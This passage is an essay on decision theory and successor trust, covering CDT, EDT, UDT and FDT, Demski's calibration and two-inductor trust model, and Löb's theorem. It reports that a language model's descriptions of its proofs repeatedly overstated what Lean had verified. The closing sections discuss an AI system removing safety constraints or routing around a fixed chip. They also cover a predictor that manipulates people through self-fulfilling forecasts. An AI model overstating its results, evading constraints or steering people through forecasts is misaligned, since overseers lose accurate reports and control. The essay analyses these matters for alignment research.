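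Critics of functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT, have used such cases against it. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026) describes a hypothetical government that tortures everyone who thinks FDT is correct, so that believing in FDT would not make people better off.

MacAskill (2019) gives a more ordinary example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, pointing out that nobody could carry out the calculations of CDT, EDT or FDT at every moment. He follows rough rules that are much easier to compute, and is glad that he does. An agent with a slow processor has good reason to replace its expected-utility calculation with a reflex if a branch is falling towards it. If recommending such a replacement counted against a theory, no theory that takes long to apply could be correct.

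The usual reply is that only fair problems count, since for any theory one can invent an Omega that destroys its followers. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a fair problem as one in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem. The third premise then becomes that a correct theory never recommends its own replacement in a fair problem. The payment for alphabetical code no longer matters, because it depends on what the code contains rather than what the agent does.

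MacAskill replies that this begs the question. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they cannot define the class of fair problems exactly, and MacAskill thinks they give no reason to care about it. He also denies that FDT does better than CDT in Newcomb's problem by any standard that both sides accept. Causal decision theorists hold that two-boxing has the higher expected utility there, so anyone who says one-boxers do better has already rejected their way of calculating it.

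Formal definitions such as Policy Fairness remove the vagueness but not the circularity, because we still have to choose between definitions. We consider four things that an environment might be allowed to respond to.

| The environment may respond to | Newcomb's problem | Counterfactual mugging | Payment for alphabetical code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, once the agent has taken them | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair |
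| Actions, including forecasts of them | Fair | Unfair | Unfair |
| What the agent would do in any situation | Fair | Fair | Unfair |
| The agent's code | Fair | Fair | Fair |

Counterfactual mugging fails the second standard because, when the coin lands tails, Omega gives $100 to an agent that would have paid and nothing to an agent that would have refused, although neither has done anything. The problem is fair only if Omega is allowed to respond to an action that the agent never takes.

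A supporter of CDT can adopt the first standard and dismiss Newcomb's problem as a reward for having a certain kind of mind. A supporter of EDT can adopt the second and dismiss counterfactual mugging. A supporter of UDT will prefer the third, which is roughly the standard under which the tiling theorems hold. So the test isn't neutral between these theories. It can still reveal an inconsistency, for example in the views of a person who follows CDT but agrees that Omega treats the two agents fairly.

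Designers have another reason to look beyond the first standard. If other people can read an agent's code, the agent will have to deal with their predictions of its behavior, whether or not a philosopher calls this fair. But the designers are then asking which agent to build, which may not be the same question as which actions are rational.

### Acts and policies as different things to evaluate

Moral philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness, which determines whether an act is right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing what to do. In chess, you win by checkmating your opponent's king, but players who think only about checkmate will lose to players who follow advice about openings and the values of the pieces. MacAskill thinks that supporters of FDT have mixed up the two. He considers CDT and EDT criteria for acts, while FDT seems to him to be an account of the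 best procedure to have, so he finds it odd to treat them as rivals.

MacAskill prefers to evaluate everything by CDT, including acts, rules and characters. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, it may be right to defect but also right to be the sort of person who cooperates, because others can often tell what sort of person you are. Cooperating is then an irrational act that results from a disposition it is rational to have. MacAskill doesn't call this rational irrationality, since no single thing is both rational and irrational.

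Applying this to the agent facing Newcomb's problem removes the contradiction. According to CDT, the agent is right to install the patch tonight, even though the patch will make it wrongly take one box tomorrow, when the right act would be to take both. These three verdicts are consistent, so we can't infer from them whether CDT is correct.

In *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*, Cole Wyeth draws a similar distinction between theories of the best action, the best policy and the best agent. A policy theory allows for an environment that can read the agent's policy. An agent theory, he explains in *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, is about how best to build a physical agent, and must account even for the limits on its computing power. Wyeth classes CDT as an action theory and EDT as sometimes a policy theory, so the debate over which is better seems silly to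 him. He also warns that a theory of the best thing to build may have little to do with rational choice, since the best thing to build may be a boat if the world is about to flood.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* goes further and names the second subject "commitment theory". Decision theory would cover which choices are rational, and commitment theory would cover how to make our later selves act irrationally when that benefits us. The post recommends making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who makes this commitment will act much as FDT recommends, without having to believe that these actions are rational.

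According to the post, MacAskill's proposal also has a gap. Suppose Omega decides whom to ask for money by looking at a distant digit of π instead of tossing a coin. Once you learn that the digit is odd, you know it could never have been even. If you had not already formed a disposition for this situation, evaluating dispositions by your present beliefs gives you no reason to pay. The general commitment covers cases nobody foresaw, because under it you work out afterwards what you should have committed to.

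Evaluating acts separately from policies looks most attractive in extreme cases. In MacAskill's Bomb problem, you must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but you can see a bomb in it that will burn you to death if you take it. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right-hand box. The 2026 post specifies that she predicted what you would do on seeing the bomb, which the original leaves unclear. FDT recommends taking the left-hand box.

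The recommendation comes from comparing policies in advance. An agent that would take the left-hand box even with a bomb in it will almost certainly find no bomb and save $100, with a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death. This is a good trade for anyone who values their life at less than $10²⁶. But you already know that the bomb is there. MacAskill holds that when you know exactly what each act will cause, you should choose the act with the best result, and FDT violates this principle. He can agree that it was good to be an agent that would take the box with the bomb and still think that taking it is a mistake.

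This reconciliation protects CDT from the argument, but it gives a CDT agent no reason to trust its successor. Tonight's agent will want to overrule tomorrow's precisely because tomorrow's agent will perform the acts that are right by CDT's standard. Someone who accepts MacAskill's view would therefore still need an account of which policies to install and when.

### How to put an agent into a problem

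Demski rejects the idea that updateless and updateful theories answer different questions. He distinguishes several stances a decision theorist might take. On the advice stance, we ask what an agent should do given its beliefs and available actions, a combination Demski calls a decision-point. On the design stance, we choose a decision procedure, which assigns an action to every decision-point, and ask how well it performs.

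From the design stance, a decision problem is something like a test rig. We put in a procedure, and the rig tests what it would do at one or more decision-points, then outputs a course of events and an amount of utility. The rig can't read the procedure's source code, so it can't reward an agent for alphabetical code that the agent never uses.

MacAskill presents Bomb as a decision-point, since the story begins with the bomb already in front of you. In a comment on MacAskill's critique, Demski insists that every decision problem should clearly specify how agents come to face it. Bomb includes a predictor who could have left the box empty, so Demski thinks we may judge an agent by how it does across all the cases the predictor creates.

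MacAskill objected that judging by prior beliefs gives absurd results. If you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches and have since found out that you prefer hummus, you should obviously choose hummus. Demski agrees, and UDT also recommends hummus, because the best policy before tasting either was to choose whichever sandwich you turned out to prefer. Prior and updated beliefs lead to different choices only in problems such as Bomb, where somebody responds to what you would have done.

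The design stance also shows that some familiar problems can't arise as described. One example is a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor. The predictor fills the large box if the agent, on finding it empty, would leave the $1,000 in the small box. CDT and EDT agents would take the $1,000, so they find the large box empty and receive only $1,000. A UDT agent would leave it, so it finds the large box full, takes both boxes and receives $1,001,000. From the advice stance, UDT gives terrible advice to someone who sees that the large box is empty, but from the design stance, a UDT agent is never in that situation.

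In the smoking lesion problem, by contrast, the difficulty lies in the statistics themselves. Suppose that 500 out of 1,000 people have the lesion, and that 450 of them smoke, as do 50 of the other 500. Then 90% of smokers have the lesion. But if everyone follows CDT and would enjoy smoking, all 1,000 will smoke, and only 50% of smokers will have the lesion. If everyone followed EDT and abstained, there would be no smokers. A CDT agent that knows how it chooses can't believe both that the original statistics are accurate and that they apply to people like itself.

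Demski calls a problem calibrated for an agent when the agent's expectations match what happens. The transparent boxes problem is calibrated for any procedure, because we can check what the procedure would do on seeing an empty box, fill the box accordingly and then let it choose. The smoking lesion problem isn't calibrated for CDT. He argues that doing badly in a problem a theory could never be in shouldn't count against the theory. He usually counts this impossibility in the theory's favour, although he expects exceptions.

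Not everyone shares his intuition about which problem is defective. One reader thought the smoking lesion was well defined, since an imperfect correlation leaves a person some freedom, while a perfect predictor makes certain choices inconsistent with the problem as described. A defender of the older approach can cite David Lewis, who wanted CDT to advise agents that are partly irrational and don't fully know their own minds. Such an agent might smoke because of a lesion without realising it. Demski answers that designers don't build in such flaws on purpose, and that even an agent without direct insight into its own reasoning should learn from observing its own behaviour.

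We can use calibration to justify setting some problems aside without referring to CDT, EDT or UDT. But Demski defines calibration in two ways, and the definitions favour different theories. Under the first, the rig may query what an agent would do after any observation, even one that never happens. If we also judge procedures by their average utility, UDT is optimal, so agents should accept Omega's deal in counterfactual mugging.

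The second definition requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate every time the rig consults it. Omega may still imagine an agent looking at a full box, but that agent must know that it might exist only in Omega's imagination. It then has the information it needs to choose well using its updated beliefs, so this definition suits updateful theories. Demski prefers the first definition because he thinks it covers more problems, though he could imagine being persuaded that the two cover the same ones. A causal decision theorist can also refuse to judge procedures by their average utility. So the circularity MacAskill complained of remains, though it is less obvious.

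Demski also concedes that UDT has a disadvantage that CDT and EDT avoid. UDT can't choose without a prior, and a decision-point contains the agent's present beliefs but not its prior, so the designer has to supply one. Whether a UDT agent pays Omega, for example, depends on the probability that its prior gives to heads. For each calibrated problem there is a prior with which UDT does best, but no single UDT agent does best in all of them. It is also unclear which mathematical truths a prior should already include. CDT and EDT do well in fewer problems, but they need only the agent's present beliefs (and, for CDT, information about causes).

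Real agents are often badly mistaken about their circumstances, and updating on evidence doesn't guarantee they will become calibrated. So Demski would eventually like to replace the calibration assumption with results about what an agent can learn. Until then, his tests apply to agents that understand their situation from the start.

### Should one agent's decisions fight each other?

Under naturalism, the last of Demski's stances, we look at agents as they occur in the world, without asking how some other procedure would have performed. Demski thinks this counts against decision-points, though it might seem to favour them because we observe the agent making one particular choice. We recognise something as an agent because many of its parts serve shared purposes. A shark's skin helps it glide through water, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. He expects an agent's decisions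 to share a purpose too, so good advice shouldn't set them against each other.

This is the best reason so far for accepting the third premise. A CDT agent that pays $979,000 to stop its successor from taking an extra $1,000 looks less like a single agent than like two agents in conflict. The principle also explains why some self-modifications don't count against a theory. An agent that is paid to add alphabetical code isn't in conflict with its later self, which values the money just as much.

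Demski suggests one way to make the principle exact, though he doesn't think it is the only way. A procedure involves conflict if another procedure would be at least as good from the point of view of every decision-point and better from some. In the button problem, the procedure of pressing red twice involves conflict, because a procedure that chose green would be better from the point of view of both presses.

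In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, neither policy fails the test, because a policy of paying is worse than refusing for the agent that sees heads and better for the agent that sees tails.

Demski accepts this. An agent that cares only about the world it actually lives in, and treats the result of the coin toss as part of finding out what it cares about, may refuse Omega without internal conflict. He pictures agents on a scale, though he says this picture is not fully worked out. An agent that regards every fact as bearing on what it should value can be completely updateful, while one that is certain of its values from the beginning should be completely updateless.

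This concession considerably weakens the original argument. Before the toss, an EDT agent that adds up its gains and losses would still pay up to $45 to bind its later self. It is therefore reflectively unstable, but refusing passes the test, because binding would make things worse for the agent that sees heads. So a principle against infighting is easier to defend than reflective stability, but it rules out fewer theories. To get from that principle to reflective stability, we would have to show that the agent before the toss is entitled to decide for both of its later selves, which updateful theorists deny.

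### CDT agents that might be simulations

The second premise, that CDT recommends its own replacement, also depends on what a CDT agent believes about itself. Wyeth says he would take one box in Newcomb's problem because there seems to be a 50% chance that he is in the predictor's simulation. If he knew he wasn't, he would take both.

With these beliefs, CDT recommends one-boxing. If the agent is in the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs it $1,000. At equal odds, one-boxing is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000, or $499,500. This calculation assumes that the simulated agent cares about money the real agent will receive. If it does, the agent doesn't need a patch, because it already one-boxes.

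In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) investigate how far this idea extends. They compare CDT's choices with the best advance policy, the one with the highest expected utility when we treat following it as evidence about everything that depends on it. They suggest that an agent might think it could be a prediction even when nobody is literally running a simulation, because anything guaranteed to act as it does is like a copy of it in the relevant respects.

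A less accurate predictor makes it harder to say what the agent should believe. Suppose the predictor is right 75% of the time because she tosses a coin. On heads, she fills the box at random. On tails, she simulates the agent and uses the simulation's choice as her prediction. The agent could then be the real agent after heads, the real agent after tails, or the simulation after tails. Cooper and colleagues use a rule called Generalised Thirding, which weights each possibility by the expected number of instances of the agent in it. Here each possibility gets a probability of one third. One-boxing is then better by about $332,667 ($333,333 − $667), so CDT again agrees with the best advance policy.

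Their main example is stranger. Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with her twin, Theodora, who has to make the choice twice and remembers nothing in between. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate each time with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

We would get this probability if Theodora simulated Dorothea three times, followed the majority five times out of six and otherwise did the opposite. Two choices with three simulations each make six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea assigns a probability of 6/7 to being in a simulation.

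CDT may now accept more than one policy. Cooper and colleagues count a policy as acceptable if an agent that expects to follow it sees no better action. Dorothea's payoff is 3 if everyone cooperates, 5 if only she defects, 0 if only she cooperates and 2 otherwise, so her expected utility in advance is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)². Three policies are acceptable:

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Expected utility in advance | |
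|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 | The worst of all possible policies |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 | The best of all possible policies |

Cooper and colleagues prove that the best advance policy is always acceptable to CDT, given suitable beliefs, if the dependence is differentiable. Differentiable means that a slight change in the agent's policy changes the behaviour of everything that depends on it at a definite rate. If the dependence is only continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps, they replace the problem with a series of increasingly close approximations based on simulations. Some of the policies acceptable to CDT in these approximations approach the best advance policies in the original problem. They also assume that the things that depend on the agent randomise independently each time they act, and show that this assumption is necessary.

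With jumps, the method can fail altogether. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one problem, no reasonable beliefs make the best advance policy acceptable. Beliefs are reasonable here if the agent gives some probability to being each exact copy of itself that may exist, and none to being in a situation that can't occur.

A simple threshold shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose a predictor fills the opaque box if the agent one-boxes with a probability of at least one half, and leaves it empty otherwise. The best policy is to one-box with a probability of one half, which is worth $1,000,500. For CDT to accept this policy, the agent must find both actions equally good, so the $1,000 it would gain by two-boxing if it is real must balance what it would lose if it is the prediction. If the transparent box holds $2,000 instead, the best policy is the same, but the gain and loss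 no longer balance unless the agent's beliefs about whether it is real or the prediction change with the amount in the box. Cooper and colleagues sensibly assume that these beliefs don't change.

These results weaken the argument against CDT, because a CDT agent's wish to replace its theory depends partly on its certainty that it is the real agent. A causal decision theorist can therefore keep CDT and change the agent's beliefs. The same response works in counterfactual mugging. If Omega simulates the agent only after tails, an agent that seems to see heads should think it equally likely that it is real and that it is Omega's simulation. By CDT's calculation, paying is then worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10, or $45, without any updateless reasoning. Demski's second definition of calibration allows for such an agent. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* (2026) likewise separates the question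 of how choices made before and after receiving information are related from the question of what to suppose when considering an action, but warns that the answers constrain each other.

The defence requires an agent to take seriously the possibility that it is itself a forecast, which somebody made from its genes or its resemblance to a twin. Many causal decision theorists will find this harder to believe than the claim that two-boxing is rational. The defence also doesn't make the agent reflectively stable. If Dorothea expects to defect, she has no reason to do anything else, yet she would give up as much as 0.11 in advance to be someone who cooperates 88% of the time. Like the agent that presses red twice, she can be stuck with an inferior policy because she has no reason to depart from it at any single choice, and a commitment would get her out of it.

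## Whether decision theory and successor trust are one problem or two

The main reason for treating decision theory and successor trust as separate problems is that a decision theory ranks an agent's options given its beliefs, but doesn't determine whether the agent should believe what its successor concludes. Even if philosophers agreed on a theory that never recommends its own replacement in a fair problem, an agent that followed it would still have to decide whether to hand control to a successor whose reasoning it can't reproduce.

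The claim that decision theory and successor trust are two problems can be about structure, meaning that an agent can satisfy the demands of decision theory without having grounds to trust its successors, or have those grounds without satisfying the demands. It can also be about research strategy, meaning that researchers will make faster progress if they work on each problem alone. Even if the structural claim is true, working on the problems separately could be a bad strategy.

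### Two conditions for trust

Even when an agent and its successor have the same aims, trust depends on at least two conditions. First, the decision rule must be consistent over time, so that the agent and its successor, given the same beliefs, prefer the same action for the successor to take. Second, the agent must be able to justify believing the conclusions its successor will act on. There are examples of agents that meet both conditions, only the first, only the second, or neither.

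| | The agent can justify belief in its successor's reasoning | The agent can't justify it |
|---|---|---|
| **The rule agrees with itself over time** | An expected-utility agent whose successor will see a signal that is right 80% of the time, with no predictor involved | An agent that acts only on proofs, with a successor that uses the same proof system |
| **The rule disagrees with itself over time** | A CDT agent that expects a predictor to read its code before it faces Newcomb's problem | A CDT agent that always loses at Matching Pennies |

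Only the agent with the signal accepts its successor unchanged. The CDT agent in Newcomb's problem agrees with everything its successor will believe but still patches it. The proof-based agent would make the same choices as its successor, but Löb's theorem prevents it from approving the successor.

The Matching Pennies player values each side of the coin at 0.5 but values "whatever I do" at 0. Suppose that tomorrow it can leave the game and receive 0.2. Tomorrow's agent will compare 0.2 with 0.5, stay in the game and lose. Tonight's agent thinks of tomorrow's move only as "whatever my successor does", so it values staying at 0 and would install a patch that makes the successor leave. It rejects both its successor's estimate of what staying is worth and its successor's choice to stay.

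The two mixed cells show that neither condition implies the other. This holds even if the proof-based agent is a poor example because it refuses only due to its rule of acting on proofs, which is itself a decision rule. An expected-utility agent can be in the same position. The self-trust theorem for logical inductors covers only later stages of the same inductor, so an agent that has to hand over to a different reasoner needs other grounds for belief.

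An agent can meet one condition without the other, as in the mixed cells, but researchers may still have to solve the two problems together, because an agent needs to meet both conditions and a fix for one can make the other harder to meet. For example, UDT makes an agent's choices agree over time by judging them all from its prior. If the agent has limited computing power, that prior may be almost arbitrary, and an agent that relies on it may ignore what its successor works out.

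Demski and Garrabrant point out another problem with UDT. Comparing whole policies takes far more calculation than comparing actions, and UDT leaves that work to the agent's earlier self, which is smaller and less capable because an agent grows by learning.

### Löb's theorem in an ordinary choice

Löb's theorem can also prevent a proof-based agent from making a simple choice that involves no successor. In the five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant take from a 2013 note by Fallenstein, an agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It knows its own code and how its environment works. It searches at length for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds one in which x is greater than y, and otherwise it takes the $10.

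Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing".

1. Suppose the agent's proof system proves P. Given enough time, the agent will find the proof and take the $5.
2. It will then get $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It won't take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
4. The proof system can follow these steps, so it proves that if P is provable, then P is true.
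5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P, and the agent takes the $5.

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent is wrong about what would happen if it did something it provably won't do. Nobody has a satisfactory formal account of such suppositions, which is also why functional decision theory remains incomplete. An agent considering an edit to its successor has to make them too, because it must estimate what would follow from each edit, including the ones it will reject. The five-and-ten problem is therefore better evidence than the table that a theory of trust needs some results from decision theory.

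Replacing proofs with probabilities only partly removes the difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that is confident it will turn left. It thinks it would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and much else would go wrong. It always turns left because it expects turning right to be terrible.

If the agent sometimes acts at random, it will learn what happens when it turns right. But random trials can mislead an agent whose code other people can read. Suppose it applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer wants a guard who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it. The interviewer can't foresee a random theft, and may see no point in punishing one, so stealing looks profitable whenever the agent tries it. But an agent with a settled policy of stealing wouldn't get the job, because the interviewer would see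 that policy in its code. Learning from experience can therefore teach an agent the value of single actions while misleading it about the policies it might install in a successor.

Research on trust has also needed assumptions about how the agent chooses. In 2019 Demski and Garrabrant noted that the existing results on Vingean reflection covered only limited decision procedures, such as accepting any action that passes a threshold. They also warned that an agent can trust its successor too readily. In what they call the procrastination paradox, an agent puts off a task because its future self can do it later. If the pump agent has to clear a drain at some point, and every night expects tomorrow's agent to clear it, the drain never gets cleared. An agent that checked only whether its successor was willing and able to clear the drain would not detect the problem.

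### How researchers have divided the work

The research agenda that Soares and Fallenstein wrote for MIRI in 2014, and later revised, lists decision theory and Vingean reflection separately. Demski and Garrabrant describe it as a list of "various things it would be valuable to understand about aligning AI systems". A list made for that purpose doesn't imply anything about whether its items are connected.

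In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant use four headings. Decision theory covers how an agent should act, and embedded world-models covers how it should think when the world is larger than the agent. Robust delegation, which includes Vingean reflection, covers how an agent can produce successors and helpers that deserve its trust. Subsystem alignment covers how to keep an agent's own parts from working against it. Demski and Garrabrant describe these as "different subproblems of the same unified concept" rather than four separate problems.

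Their reason is that the difficulties all arise because an agent like Emmy is a small part of her own world. Because the world is larger than she is, it may contain copies of her, and then she faces Newcomblike problems. She is too small to think everything through, so she would benefit from a more capable successor. And because she is made of parts, she can produce one by altering herself.

Learning also connects decision theory to successor trust. In ordinary problems, Bayesian updating keeps an agent's actions on Monday from conflicting with its actions on Tuesday. But a Bayesian agent must consider every possibility from the start, and Emmy is too small to do that. She must revise her beliefs in some other way, and agents that do so "tend to get into wars with their future selves". A decision rule may therefore produce conflicting actions over time because of how the agent learns, even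 when no predictor is involved.

Problems with a common source don't always have a common solution. Someone could accept everything in *Embedded Agency* about Emmy and still expect separate theories of choice and trust to solve most of each problem.

The two documents also disagree less than their layouts suggest. Demski and Garrabrant describe theirs as largely a reorganisation of the earlier agenda. They say both sets of problems came from asking which parts of real-world optimisation seemed most confusing. They changed the purpose from listing what would be useful for AI safety to investigating one central puzzle. They worry that developers will build powerful systems while relying on confused ideas about what an agent is. They don't predict that a machine will cause an accident because it is bad at imagining its alternatives.

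### Decision theory as a route to trust

Demski has since changed his mind about how much of his own work should go into decision theory. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), he advertised a project for AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. The project aimed to develop theories inspired by UDT that wouldn't recommend their own replacement, then to prove tiling theorems for them. He also wanted to use tiling as a requirement strict enough to rule out most existing decision theories.

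He thought computational uncertainty offered the clearest open problems, but he could already imagine researchers solving them all without learning much about when people can trust AI systems. The results would mainly concern AI systems that trust each other and have completely settled values, whereas people are often unsure what they value.

Demski therefore hoped to remove assumptions one at a time. Open-minded updatelessness would let an agent defer to a prior it didn't fully know. Other researchers had studied machines that defer to values they don't fully know. He hoped to combine these ideas and generalise further, to reach an "empty" tiling structure that could hold many kinds of beliefs, values and decision theories. An AI system built this way might do what people would want in its situation, even if their policy was irrational by some definition.

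If this worked, it would separate trust from decision theory more thoroughly than any result so far. But the structure would still need some decision-theoretic content. Suppose a group of people who follow CDT build a machine that will face Newcomb's problem tomorrow, and the predictor will read its code at dawn. Tonight they want the machine to take one box, but once the predictor has read the code, they will want it to take both. "What people would want in this situation" therefore has two answers, and the designers must decide which one the machine should follow. Tonight's answer gives it something like Son of CDT, and tomorrow's gives it CDT.

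### When one inductor should trust another

By 2026 Demski had made decision theory a lower priority. In MATS's *Abram Demski*, an undated profile for a programme in which he supervises newer AI safety researchers, he explains that he wants to model "something incrementally closer to what happens in frontier labs". In another, apparently older, version of the profile, he plans to start with an agent that trusts itself, and he considers familiarity with UDT more important in applicants than familiarity with logical induction. The version that announces the change doesn't mention UDT among the things he looks for, and it says his current project relies heavily on logical induction.

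He hasn't said that his earlier questions were mistaken. According to MATS, he thinks that a safety technique is only as good as the argument for it, and that researchers should state their assumptions, accept some simplifications at first and then make the model more realistic. His change of priorities is largely a choice about which simplifications to accept first.

The new model contains two logical inductors. The first represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the second represents the progress of AI. Both are updateful, since they judge by their current beliefs. Demski wants to know when the first should trust the second.

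He takes his standard of trust from Dorst and colleagues, whose principle of Total Trust describes when an agent would rather let an expert decide. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) extends their work to AI. It defines "universal delegation" as being willing to hand over any decision. If the two parties have the same values and face the same problems, universal delegation is equivalent to Total Trust. If their values differ, universal delegation requires the parties to be almost perfectly aligned.

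Delegating only some decisions requires much less alignment than delegating all of them, because the delegate's greater ability can make up for some difference in values. Suppose a financial adviser will add $2,000 to a client's savings and charge $500 in fees that the client would rather not pay. The client still gains $1,500 by using the adviser, but shouldn't let the adviser decide how large the fees will be. Universal delegation includes that decision, which is why it leaves so little room for a difference in values.

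In a 2026 post, *what comes with cheap math*, Demski says that he and Anson Berns have been translating the results on deference into the language of logical inductors. They then check whether particular designs for a trustworthy inductor meet the standard. Berns focuses on negative results and Demski on positive ones. They do much of the mathematics with Claude Opus 4.8, a language model, and have it verify the results in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

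Demski warns readers to treat these results with caution because he hadn't yet read the Lean proofs or even the theorem statements. He had several times found large gaps between the model's descriptions of its results and what Lean had verified, and he expected to find more. Lean also can't verify that a valid theorem accurately describes people and AI systems. The project therefore offers a promising way to state the problem, but no theorems to rely on yet.

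### What the two-inductor model leaves out

Demski lists three omissions in *what comes with cheap math*. The agents in the model two-box and ignore updatelessness. The model doesn't handle self-fulfilling prophecies. It also covers only outer alignment, which is choosing a goal to train a system towards, and leaves out whether the trained system will adopt that goal.

If Newcomblike problems matter, people could have good reason to believe everything the AI inductor believes and still want to change how it acts. For example, a group whose machine was about to face Newcomb's problem would want to install the one-boxing patch. The standard of trust is also weaker than the one in *Understanding Trust*, because people who would let the AI inductor decide might still prefer a patched version.

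Self-fulfilling prophecies are harder to set aside, because they can arise whenever people believe what an AI system tells them. If a system tells a town that there is a 90% chance of a water shortage, households will fill their bathtubs and very probably cause one. If it announces a 5% chance, they won't, and a shortage will be unlikely. Either forecast would be accurate once the town had heard it. A system that aims only for accuracy has no reason to choose the forecast that avoids a shortage, and a system with other aims could choose whichever forecast serves them.

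Demski and Garrabrant treat this as part of the Newcomblike problem. A predictor that shares its predictions can control people by choosing among the ones that would come true. But people determine which ones would come true by how they would respond to each. If the households resolve not to hoard water whatever they hear, a forecast of 90% will be wrong, and an accurate system won't make it. To choose well, the households have to compare whole patterns of response, including responses to forecasts they may never hear. UDT was designed to make such comparisons. The human inductor in Demski's model doesn't make them, although the machine it is learning to trust is a predictor.

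Demski's choice is still defensible as a research strategy. Whichever decision theory is right, people need some way to justify believing a more capable reasoner, and the table's right-hand column contains agents that lack one. A model that ignores updatelessness could identify reasoners that nobody should trust, but it couldn't show that leaving a trusted reasoner unmodified is the best choice when others are predicting that reasoner's actions.

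### Keeping part of the system fixed

Readers of *Seeking Collaborators* suggested other ways to simplify the problem. One was to start with a program that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly and introduce a small error into its code without changing its objective. The damaged program would have a reason to turn itself back into the original, and researchers could study how it might do so before trying larger errors. The experiment would separate self-modification from Newcomb's problem, because nobody predicts the program's choices. But the researchers would know in advance which version is best, so they would learn little about trusting a successor that nobody can fully evaluate.

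Another reader proposed assuming a "fixed meta level", meaning that some part of the learning algorithm would never change, though the system it produced could still become very powerful. The pump agent might, for example, keep its learning routine on a chip that it can't rewrite and learn more about the river every day. It would never have to judge a replacement for its whole way of reasoning. The reader thought this assumption might make it easier to argue that the system will end up with desirable properties, and considered current deep learning an example of this general type. Developers know a network's training procedure but not the algorithm the trained network carries out.

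Demski replied by asking how anyone could become confident that such a system wouldn't fully improve itself. If we don't know its algorithm, we can't rule out that it contains inner agents with their own opinions about self-improvement. The reader suggested looking for arguments about where the learning process converges. Demski answered that interesting learning systems take too long to converge for such arguments to be enough. The reader then suggested that good guarantees about the whole system would imply limits on its parts, but conceded that people are probably not competent enough to arrange suitable training within two decades.

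*An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* gives a more general reason for doubt. Where many strong processes are pursuing goals, nothing lasts unless something makes it last, so designers who want a feature to persist must know what would keep it in place. The post allows for exceptions, and a physical barrier might be one, but the pump agent's chip wouldn't stop the agent from writing a second program on another computer and giving that program control of the pumps. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski says that if a system would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its designers are effectively fighting it. He therefore prefers safeguards that the system would choose to keep, even if nobody plans to let it modify itself.

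If a barrier prevented every edit and every new successor, the pump agent would count as trusting its successor, because it would have no modifications to prefer. It could still lose money to predictors, since a CDT agent that can't install the one-boxing patch will take both boxes. The people who built the barrier could still change the system, so they would have to decide whether to trust its reasoning.
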